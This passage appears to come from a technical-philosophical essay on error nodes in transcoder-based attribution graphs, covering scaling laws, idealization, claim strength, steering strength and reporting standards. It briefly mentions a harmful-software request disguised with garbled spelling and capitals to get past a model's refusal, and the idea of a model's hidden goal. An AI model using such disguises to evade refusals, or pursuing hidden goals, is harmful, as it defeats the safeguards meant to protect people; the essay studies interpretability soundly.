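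The replacement model has an advantage over most idealizations in science when it comes to the size of the error, since a researcher can compute the error exactly for any prompt. This requires running the original model first, whereas physicists can calculate the size of the error in an idealized pendulum from theory before anyone has built the pendulum. Rough forecasts may still be possible for the replacement model. For the SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied, a linear function of the activation predicted most of the variation in the error's squared length. If transcoders behave similarly, a researcher could estimate the size of an error, though not its direction, without running the MLP.

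A distortion of known size can still make a model unfit for its purpose. Sullivan gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. The shortcut was deliberate and easy to state, but it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways. Transcoder errors are also uneven. In one of the CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, unexplained variance was far higher in the middle layers than in the early ones. A graph built with that CLT may therefore give too little credit to features that the model computes in its middle layers.

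### How far larger dictionaries can reduce the error

The third test requires a principled route to correction. The usual way to shrink error nodes is to train a larger dictionary, and Zhuo and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained CLTs with between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, keeping the number of active features and everything else the same. The results followed a power law,

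FVU ∝ m^(−0.16)

where m is the number of features per layer. Doubling m multiplies the FVU by 2^(−0.16), or about 0.895, which is a reduction of about 11 percent. To halve the FVU, m has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.16) = 2^6.25, or about 76.

They also varied k, the average number of active features per layer, from 5 to 20, and found that FVU ∝ k^(−0.13). The Cross-Layer TopK CLT from their main comparison had an FVU of 27 percent with 1.2 million features in total, 360 of them active per token. The two laws give these ways to bring it down to 13.5 percent:

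| What grows | Growth needed | Features in total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary only | 76-fold | 90 million | 360 |
| Active features only | 207-fold | 1.2 million | 74,000 |
| Both in step | 11-fold | 13 million | 3,900 |

The last row assumes that the two laws still hold when both numbers grow together, which the experiments didn't test. The second route would produce a graph that no one could read, with 74,000 active features for each token. Halving FVU makes the typical error vector only 29 percent shorter, because FVU is a squared measure. Halving the vector's length would take about 5,800 times as many features if the number of active features stayed the same.

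All of these figures extrapolate from a fourfold range, over which the FVU fell by only about 20 percent. Under the law for dictionary size, the FVU would be 33.8 percent at 8,192 features per layer, 30.2 percent at 16,384 and 27.1 percent at 32,768. But a curve that levels off at 15 percent can match the first and last values and give 30.1 percent in the middle. Measurements in this range could hardly distinguish the two curves, yet on the second the FVU would never reach 13.5 percent. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the total error in Engels and colleagues' SAE results seemed to level off as the SAEs grew.

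Even if the power law holds, it describes what happens in training runs and doesn't explain what the error consists of. Sullivan's account of the ideal gas law shows what a principled correction looks like. Physicists can derive a more accurate law, the virial equation, from statistical mechanics:

PV/nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B depends on the forces between pairs of molecules, C on interactions among three at once, and so on. In a thin gas, n/V is small, so the added terms are tiny and can be dropped, which leaves the ideal gas law. The theory determines each term separately, so working out C doesn't change B.

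A researcher who trains a larger dictionary starts over rather than adding terms to a smaller one, and the features may come out differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski found few closely matching features even between two transcoders of the same size that differed only in their random starting values. Dictionary size also affects how finely the features divide concepts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers find more or fewer features depending on their own choices, and have no principled basis for preferring one division.

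A defender of larger dictionaries can reply that a theory supports using them. If models store more concepts than they have neurons, a dictionary that is too small will miss some, and a larger one should pick them up. Engels and colleagues found support for this in the middle layers of the Gemma models, where larger SAEs mainly reduced the linearly predictable part of the error, which is where missing features should be. Enlarging the dictionary is therefore better than a blind fit. But the part of the error that is not linearly predictable hardly changed, and the theory gives no reason to expect still larger dictionaries to remove it.

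### Whether a better fit means a more similar mechanism

McMullin held that successful corrections support a model because their success would be a mystery if the model were wrong. But a larger dictionary can easily fit better and still be wrong about the mechanism.

The extreme case is a lookup table. Suppose all inputs to an MLP have the same length. The table has one feature for each input in the training data. That feature's encoder vector points in the direction of the input, its threshold is just high enough to exclude all the other training inputs, and its decoder vector produces the correct output. Every error on the training data is zero and only one feature is active per token, but the table contains no information about how the MLP works.

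Zhuo and colleagues test a dictionary on new text, which would expose a pure lookup table because the table has no entries for new inputs. But the test can miss subtler failures. The CLT in the toy model of Lange and colleagues was exact on all 16 possible inputs and still skipped the second step of the computation.

Knoks and Raleigh summarize the view of the philosopher Juan Durán, who compares typical explanations of AI systems with Ptolemy's account of why planets sometimes appear to move backward. That account doesn't give us knowledge of how planets really move. The comparison suits dictionaries particularly well, because astronomers could make Ptolemy's system fit better by adding parts, as researchers can with a dictionary. Enough circles moving on circles can reproduce almost any closed path, so a closer fit is no evidence that the circles exist.

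Durán also demands a formal connection between the explanation and the network, such as a shared structure, and complains that nobody specifies it. Knoks and Raleigh reply that such connections are too easy to find without further constraints. The local replacement model supports their reply, because its exact match with the original is as precise as a connection can be, and even a random dictionary produces it.

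Evidence that mechanisms are converging has to come from interventions. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models, larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the response and clearly worse at predicting its size. This result comes from a single 18-layer model, so it doesn't prove that larger dictionaries are generally less faithful. But it bears more directly on the third test than the scaling law does, because the scaling law concerns only outputs.

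Some would object that there is no single correct mechanism to converge on. Williams and colleagues argue that a network may not have one true decomposition, just as biologists can study an animal's organs, cells or molecules without any of these being the correct level. If so, the splitting of concepts into narrower ones in a larger dictionary isn't necessarily a failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similarly pragmatic view. It treats explanations as surrogate models fitted for a task, and lists SAEs among the methods for which the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

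This is a good answer to anyone troubled only because two dictionaries contain different features, but it doesn't justify omitting a step from the graph. Williams and colleagues want to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a graph that omits a step makes wrong predictions about interventions.

### Graphs without any error

If smaller errors are better, no error should be best. A simple way to achieve this is to build the graph from the MLP's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues mention neurons as an alternative to transcoders, and also tested a replacement model that sets every neuron below some threshold to zero. The MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions (and sometimes a constant), so the error from thresholding is exactly the sum of the contributions left out.

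Take the MLP from the two-dimensional example, whose output was (3, 1), and suppose that it has four neurons, which contribute (2, 0.5), (1.2, 0.1), (−0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, −0.2). Keeping more and more of them gives:

| Neurons kept | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First two | (3.2, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| First three | (2.9, 1.2) | (0.1, −0.2) |
| All four | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

This looks much more like the virial equation than a series of larger dictionaries does. Each omitted term is known and has a definite source, and restoring it doesn't change the others. The sequence also ends at the original MLP, and therefore at the original mechanism. By the third test, thresholded neurons are a better Galilean idealization than any transcoder.

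However, the last row simplifies nothing, because it contains every neuron, and neurons were hard to interpret in the first place. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret when they are strongly active, so each lower threshold adds neurons that are harder to interpret. The error may also shrink slowly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the result was at first worse than always predicting the average output.

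Transcoders involve the same tradeoff. If an MLP uses ReLU, a transcoder with one feature per neuron and no sparsity penalty could copy it with zero error, but the features would be the original neurons. The sparsity penalty makes the transcoder readable, and it is also one reason for the error.

This tradeoff may be hard to escape. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites results from complexity theory showing that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to generate explanations that are interpretable and also reproduce the model's predictions faithfully. These results are about explanations in general and don't rule out good explanations of particular outputs, but they are a reason not to aim to eliminate error entirely.

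Sullivan's view of the ideal gas law suggests a better goal. Physicists can put the forces between molecules back into the equation, but they keep using the simple law because it separates what matters from what doesn't. In the same way, error nodes may stay in a graph if a researcher has grounds, as the fourth test requires, to believe that whatever they contain makes no difference to the conclusion.

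### Bounding the effect of the error

On the recorded prompt, the direct effect of an error node on any feature in the local replacement model is the weight of an edge, so we don't need to bound it. But an explanation should also let us say what the original model would have done if something had been different. If the input to an MLP changes from x₀ to x₀ + δ, the local replacement model gets the new output wrong by e(x₀ + δ) − e(x₀), the amount by which the error would have changed.

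This quantity has a bound if we know how steeply the error varies. If its slope is at most K between the two inputs, the mistake is at most K times the size of δ. Consider again the MLP that computes x², with x = 3 on the recorded prompt. The fairly good transcoder computed 5x − 7, so its error is

e(x) = x² − 5x + 7

and the slope of the error is 2x − 5. Between x = 3 and x = 3.1, the slope is at most 1.2, so the mistake can't exceed 0.12. In fact it is 0.11. For the random transcoder, which computed −2x + 20, the slope of the error reaches 8.2, the bound is 0.82 and the actual mistake is 0.81. A bound of this kind would be exactly what the fourth test requires. But an error node contains only the value of e at x₀, which is 1 in one case and −5 in the other, and neither number reveals the slope.

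One might hope that small changes are safe anyway. It is true that the mistake shrinks as the change gets smaller, but the response does too:

| Change in x | Original's response | Fairly good transcoder | Random transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.0601 | 0.0500 | −0.0200 |
| 0.001 | 0.006001 | 0.005000 | −0.002000 |

The fairly good transcoder's response is about a sixth too small and the random transcoder's response has the wrong sign, no matter how small the change is. By contrast, the relative error of the simple pendulum formula, θ²/16, goes to zero with the amplitude, so anyone can make the formula as accurate as they like by keeping the swings small enough.

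To give the same guarantee, a local replacement model would have to match the original model's slopes as well as its values. Olah's Jacobian penalty is meant to achieve this during training. A researcher could also leave the transcoder as it is and measure the slope mismatch for each graph. A particular intervention changes the input in only one direction, and comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond in that direction takes little compute. If graphs recorded this comparison along with the error, readers could see which predictions about small changes to rely on. Predictions about larger changes would still need a bound on the slope over the whole distance, or a direct test in the original model.

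How tight a bound has to be depends on what the explanation is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that guaranteeing the behavior of a safety-critical system may require a more precise explanation than other uses do.

### Other ways to classify the replacement model

The replacement model's error is known exactly, but without a reliable way to correct it or a general bound on it, the model is not a controlled idealization. A weaker label may fit it better.

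The most modest option would be to call an attribution graph an approximation in Norton's sense, an inexact description of the original model that involves no second system. This is partly right, because one can calculate a feature's preactivation in the original model, and the edges into the feature split this number into parts that add up exactly. But a random dictionary splits the same sort of number just as exactly. Researchers usually want to say more, for instance that the model would have been less likely to answer "DAG" without the features for "digital". To get such a prediction from the graph, they have to consider how the replacement model would behave, which means using it as a second system.

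Graphs could instead serve as a source of hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues use them much like this, since they call their approach indirect and check the mechanisms they find by perturbing the original model. Oh and Jin reach a similar conclusion about machine learning in science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They argue that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation can support only candidate hypotheses, given outside corroboration, and not claims about the structure of the phenomenon the model was trained on. Attribution graphs are used to explain the model itself, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

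If researchers treat graphs as hypotheses, they don't have to bound the error in advance. Error nodes then help them choose what to test early, since paths that depend heavily on those nodes are good candidates. But a graph contains far more edges than anyone will ever test, and on this view the only reason to believe an untested edge is the method's track record on similar edges.

One could also claim that the idealization is controlled, but only for one prompt and small changes. The x² example shows that the error vector alone doesn't support this claim, because small changes don't guarantee small relative mistakes. The claim becomes defensible once a researcher has checked that both models respond alike to the changes in question. Sullivan finds explanations this local odd, because scientists usually idealize to get from particular cases to general patterns, whereas methods like LIME distort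 a model's general behavior to describe a single case. Sullivan suggests that this may be a new practice, "hasty generalization", and insists that its users would have to justify it.

If no single model meets the standard, Sullivan proposes using several. Chemists use two theories of the chemical bond that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. For a language model, this could mean drawing graphs of the same prompt with a CLT, with per-layer transcoders and with neurons. A step that appears in all three is less likely to be an artifact, and a disagreement, like the one over the MIT license, shows where to intervene. Sullivan warns that this approach would need a rule for weighing models that conflict. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models have similar biases. Both types of transcoder are trained to use few features and may learn the same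 shortcuts, so agreement with the neuron graph would be the most informative.

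## How much error an explanation can bear

How much error is tolerable depends on the claim. A graph in which error nodes supply 40 percent of the influence can be good evidence for one claim about a model and poor evidence for another.

Take an example from Hanna and Ameisen, who gave Qwen-3 models descriptions of professions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model with 14 billion parameters continues with "an", the article that fits "accountant". In its graph, features for "accountant" are active before the article appears, and they feed features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model plans the noun first. Someone looking at this path could make any of four claims:

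1. The path contributed to the output "an".
2. The path was enough to produce "an".
3. The path is the main way in which "an" came about.
4. No other path mattered.

Writers can easily slide from one of these to another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them. Readers could take roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typically, an experiment shows that changing a component changes the model's behavior, and the researchers then call that component "the" circuit for the behavior. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues blame the mismatch on the field's unsettled vocabulary, not on bad experiments.

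### What each claim requires of the error nodes

The claim that a path contributed tolerates the most error, because one can show that something made a difference without knowing what else did. When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, "an" became less probable in sentences that required it. Yet only a modest proportion of the influence on the output ran through these features. Much of the rest probably ran through features that detect the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike, so a path with a small share of the influence can still determine which one the model chooses.

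An explanation fails if error nodes cancel the path it describes. If a transcoder wrongly activates a feature and the error node at the same layer and token cancels it, the graph shows a path that the original model lacks. Removing the feature's contribution won't expose the mistake, because even a random feature passes that test. Researchers instead have to change something earlier on the path and check whether the later steps respond.

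Researchers often use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test whether a path was enough to produce an output. If the output changes as expected, the copied activations were enough to change it, but only with the rest of the model in place, including whatever the error nodes stand for. Hanna and Ameisen's main test has the same limit. They took sentences for which a model had failed to produce "an" and multiplied the planning features by five, which made "an" much more probable. To claim that the readable path alone was enough, one would also have to remove the errors and still get the same output.

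Calling a path the main way in which an output arose requires a comparison with paths that nobody can see. Write r for the replacement score and p for the share of influence that runs from the prompt through the mechanism in question. The error nodes account for the remaining 1 − r. In the worst case, all of it belongs to a single mechanism that the dictionary missed, so the readable mechanism is safely the larger of the two only if

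p > 1 − r

The mechanism must also be larger than every other readable one. Since p can't exceed r, no mechanism can meet both conditions when the replacement score is 0.5 or less. The best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained had an average score of 0.617, so on a typical graph a mechanism would need a share of more than 38 percent. In the per-layer transcoder graph for "telephone", which had a score of 0.37, no mechanism could qualify.

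This test is deliberately harsh. Even a short prompt has many error nodes, and they are unlikely to belong to one mechanism. But a concept that the dictionary lacks at one layer may well be missing at the next few too, so errors at different layers could be related. The test is also only approximate, because the shares ignore the signs of the edges.

The claim that no other path mattered is the hardest to support. It requires that the errors make no difference, even in combination, and that the same is true of the features left out of the diagram and the attention patterns the graph holds fixed. Supporting it also means looking for backup routes, since several circuits in a model can produce the same behavior. The claim is false for the "accountant" example, because the features that detect the need for an article also matter. It is probably false for most outputs, since Ameisen and colleagues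 often saw several mechanisms contribute in parallel. They also point out that a mechanism can be important without being necessary. Most explanations don't need this claim, but a safety argument might, for example to show that a hidden goal played no part in a model's advice.

### Decisive errors

An error contribution is decisive if a later feature or the output would change without it, meaning that the feature would switch on or off or that a different token would come out on top. The error's share of the input doesn't settle this. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, two features each have an activation threshold of 5:

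| | From features | From error | Total | Error's share | Without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature R | 9 | 6 | 15 | 40% | 9, stays active |
| Feature S | 4 | 2 | 6 | 33% | 4, switches off |

The error is decisive when it is larger than the margin by which the total exceeds the threshold. This makes it decisive in S but not in R, even though it has the smaller share in S. S has an error of 2 and a margin of 1, while R has an error of 6 and a margin of 10.

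The table assumes that all upstream nodes stay fixed when the error is removed, but upstream features may depend on errors of their own. Suppose that all of R's 9 comes from one earlier feature, T, which also has a threshold of 5 and receives 3 from a token and 3 from an error node. If we remove only R's error, R still has the 9 from T and stays active. If we remove only T's error, T switches off, but R still has the 6 from its own error and stays active. If we remove both, R receives nothing and switches off. R therefore needs at least one of the two errors, which we would miss by testing error nodes one at a time.

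The graph can also omit an error's decisive effect. If a feature with a threshold of 5 receives 7 from other features and −3 from an error node, its total is 4 and it stays off. Without the error it would be on. Since the graph contains only active features, neither this feature nor the error's edge to it appears.

The same reasoning applies to the output. If "an" leads "a" by 2 logits and the errors together contribute 3 to that lead, then "a" would lead without them, again with everything else held fixed. If "an" led by 8, removing the same errors would not change the choice.

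A large percentage of missing input can also be harmless when the total is small, because even a small gap is then a large share of it. *DifFRACT* reports how much of each target feature's input is missing from its graph after the weakest edges are removed. The median was 20.3 percent for the image model FLUX.1[dev] and 42.6 percent for another, SD3.5-medium, whose features are about ten times weaker. In 45 of the 80 graphs for SD3.5-medium, the quantity to be explained was less than 2, so a gap of under one unit became a large percentage. In the other 35, the median was 26.5 percent. When the researchers ablated features in the original models, the graphs for SD3.5-medium predicted the effects only slightly less well than those for FLUX.1[dev], with a median correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.64.

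### A refusal that nobody could trace

Ameisen and colleagues concede that in some cases error nodes hide everything of interest. In their example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for help with harmful software, in a request disguised with garbled spelling and erratic capitals. The model refuses, but almost all the graph's nodes at the garbled words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active where the answer begins, but nobody can trace them back to the words that activated them.

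An intervention might still show that the refusal features contributed to the refusal. But most people would want to know how the model detected the disguise, and the graph has no readable path for that step, so it can't support even the weakest claim about it.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is so unlike the CLT's training text. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) measured a similar effect under controlled conditions. They edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and used a CLT trained on the unedited model to draw graphs before and after each edit. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but barely changed on prompts about related facts that the edit wasn't supposed to affect.

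The completeness score fell by only about 0.06 on the edited facts, even though the error nodes had gained a great deal of influence. By the formula that links the two scores, a loss of 0.06 in completeness corresponds to a loss of 0.3 in the other score if the average path has about five edges and its length stays the same.

Both cases suggest that error is largest where a model does something that was rare or absent in its dictionary's training data. Investigators are also likely to ask about disguised requests and altered facts, so a good average score on ordinary text gives little assurance about the prompt under investigation.

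### Steering beyond natural values

The interventions that support published graphs are often far stronger than anything that happens in the model by itself. Ameisen and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their original values, and often gave features that were inactive on a prompt much higher activations than they normally reach.

They suspect that such experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely, and other parts of the paper suggest two reasons. The first is that many features have similar roles, so each carries only part of a concept. In the acronym example, the group that promotes an A in second place contains one feature, while the group for D contains six. The A group also acts on the output through another group. The second reason is that, to avoid counting a feature's effect twice, they hold the MLP outputs at fixed values over a range of layers, which suppresses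 any further effects that would have arisen inside that range.

Errors could have the same result. Suppose that a concept contributes 10 to some later feature, of which the dictionary's features supply 4 and the error nodes 6. Setting the features to zero leaves 6, and reversing them leaves 6 − 4 = 2. Only a factor of −1.5 cancels the concept completely. In general, if the features supply a fraction f of the concept's effect, the factor needed is

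M = −(1 − f) / f

If it took a factor of −5 to cancel a concept, the features under test would account for only a sixth of its effect. The rest could be in error nodes or in readable features that the researcher left out of the group. A large factor therefore suggests missing mechanism but doesn't show where it is.

Other studies needed large factors too. To change which rhyme a Qwen-3 model aimed for, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the old rhyme by −3 and those for the new one by 7, values they found by manual search. Friedman and Song tried factors up to 8 in both directions. Birardi and Paulo amplified features with a default factor of 20, and searched for a better value if that failed.

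Comparisons with random features largely rule out the possibility that such a strong intervention would produce the desired output regardless of which features the graph identified. Multiplying random features by five did not improve the Qwen-3 models' choice of article. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps among all 50 US states, the model gave the target state's capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 percent for random features, even though the search for a suitable factor was the same for both. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of features worked. Success also varied by subject, from 77.8 percent for book authors to 18.9 percent for painters' first names.

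These controls show that the chosen features have a specific effect, but not that the effect is large enough at the features' natural strength to account for what the model did. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction about steering in general, which demonstrates control over a behavior without showing that the model's own computation uses the same mechanism. Oversized steering is therefore good evidence that a path can contribute to a behavior, though weak evidence that it was enough to produce it.

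### Are partial explanations worth having?

Some researchers think opaque nodes defeat the purpose of a circuit. Researchers replaced neurons with features to get rid of components that nobody could interpret, and an error node in the middle of a path brings one back. On this view, a graph with influential error nodes only looks like a full explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits only a partial description of the model's computation, partly because of the error nodes and partly because the diagrams leave out many readable features. They still found mechanisms of interest, and interventions in the original model mostly confirmed the direction of the effects. Scientists in other fields also accept that one can establish one cause of an effect without knowing all the others.

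In Friedman and Song's experiments, the graph had a replacement score of only 0.49 after the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. They still looked for features that had appeared after the edit, and the most prominent included ones for Rome, Roman antiquity and the papacy. To test the method, they activated such features in the unedited model for 24 edits. The top 5 percent of new features raised the logit of the new answer by about 10, compared with 5.9 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. Their method had no clear advantage in suppressing the old answer.

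These results support the claim that the new features contribute to the new answer. They don't support a claim about the main way the edited model arrives at "Rome", because a score of 0.49 is just too low for any mechanism to pass the worst-case test. Friedman and Song acknowledge that the damage to the CLT limits how much of the circuit they can recover.

For some purposes a graph doesn't need to be readable, and its error nodes can be useful data even though nobody knows what they contain. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect faulty steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B from statistics of the attribution graphs, including the total and average influence of error nodes. Given one faulty and one correct step in arithmetic, the classifier ranked the faulty one as more suspect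 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative method. On school math problems the figures were 70 and 63 percent.

The objection to opaque nodes is valid against claims that a path was enough or that nothing else mattered, because both depend on what the nodes contain. It doesn't justify rejecting every graph that has error nodes. A graph can still support the claim that a path contributed, whatever the error nodes contain, but only if someone has tested that path and confirmed its contribution.

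### Why there is no agreed cut-off

The field doesn't seem to have a minimum score that a graph must reach to be credible. Ameisen and colleagues don't set one. Zhuo and colleagues use the scores to rank dictionaries but don't say how high a score must be. Friedman and Song report their score of 0.49 as a limitation, without giving a threshold.

The figures of 80 and 98 percent that recur in many papers are only the usual pruning thresholds, though they can look like standards. They determine how much of the influence stays in the diagram, not how much of it the features explain.

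A high replacement score does not guarantee a readable graph either. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph would pass any cut-off, even if no one could read it. The only threshold with a clear rationale is the worst-case condition, a replacement score above 0.5, and it applies only to claims about the main way an output arose.

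A standard could instead concern agreement between analysts. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The study used the small model GPT-2 and a well-known task in which the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Mahale varied seven choices that analysts must make, using only options from published work, and turned each resulting circuit into a standardized statement. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2 percent of the pairs of statements disagreed. Fixing the most influential choice, the evaluation metric, reduced disagreement to 59.4 percent. Fixing the circuit's size and leaving size out of the statement reduced disagreement to 27.1 percent, still above the limit Mahale had set in advance.

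This result comes from one task on an old model, and the circuits were not attribution graphs with error nodes. But it is a reason not to read a graph made with a single group of settings as *the* explanation. For attribution graphs, *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes a simple check on part of the problem. It prunes the same graph with many thresholds and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of the pruned graphs in which the edge survives. An edge that survives in 18 of 20 gets 0.9. The score covers only the thresholds tried. All the pruned graphs also come from the same dictionary and have the same error nodes, so even a perfectly stable edge can depend on a decisive error.

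Other proposals call for better reporting instead of a number. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims that a small circuit implements a task. A language model checks whether the written explanation gives explicit evidence on each point, which can catch a missing experiment more easily than a weak one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that papers should state the assumptions under which their evidence identifies a cause. In the example with features R and S, one such assumption is that upstream nodes stay fixed.

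### What a published graph should report

Every published graph should come with its replacement and completeness scores, before pruning and for the diagram that readers see. Readers also need to know the dictionary, the pruning thresholds and the exact formula for completeness, since different versions of the formula give different scores. For interventions, a paper should report the effect at natural strength (setting a feature to zero, for instance), the effect at the strength the researchers finally used, and the other strengths they tried.

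The rest depends on the claim:

| Claim | Report about the errors | Test in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| The path contributed | Any error that cancels what the path's features add at the same layer and token | Change an early step and measure the later ones; repeat with random features |
| The path was enough | The output with all errors removed together, and every decisive error on the path | Activate the path on a prompt that lacks it, at natural strength |
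| This is the main way the output arose | The errors' share next to the path's share, and the signed contribution of each to the lead over the runner-up | Compare the effect of suppressing the path with that of suppressing its strongest rivals |
| No other path mattered | An upper limit on the combined effect of all errors | Suppress everything outside the path, let attention respond, and look for backup routes |

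Most of the entries about errors take little work, because anyone who has built a local replacement model can delete its error terms and run it again. It is best to do this twice, replacing the errors first with zeros and then with average errors, since the results can differ. If the model still produces the output, the errors weren't needed for it, although they may still have contributed. If it doesn't, researchers can still claim that the path contributed if the interventions support this.

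A paper that presents several case studies should state how many prompts the researchers tried and how many graphs they set aside because error nodes dominated them. Without these counts, readers can't tell whether a clear graph is typical of the method or the best of many attempts. Ameisen and colleagues did publish the graph of the disguised request, even though it explained almost nothing.
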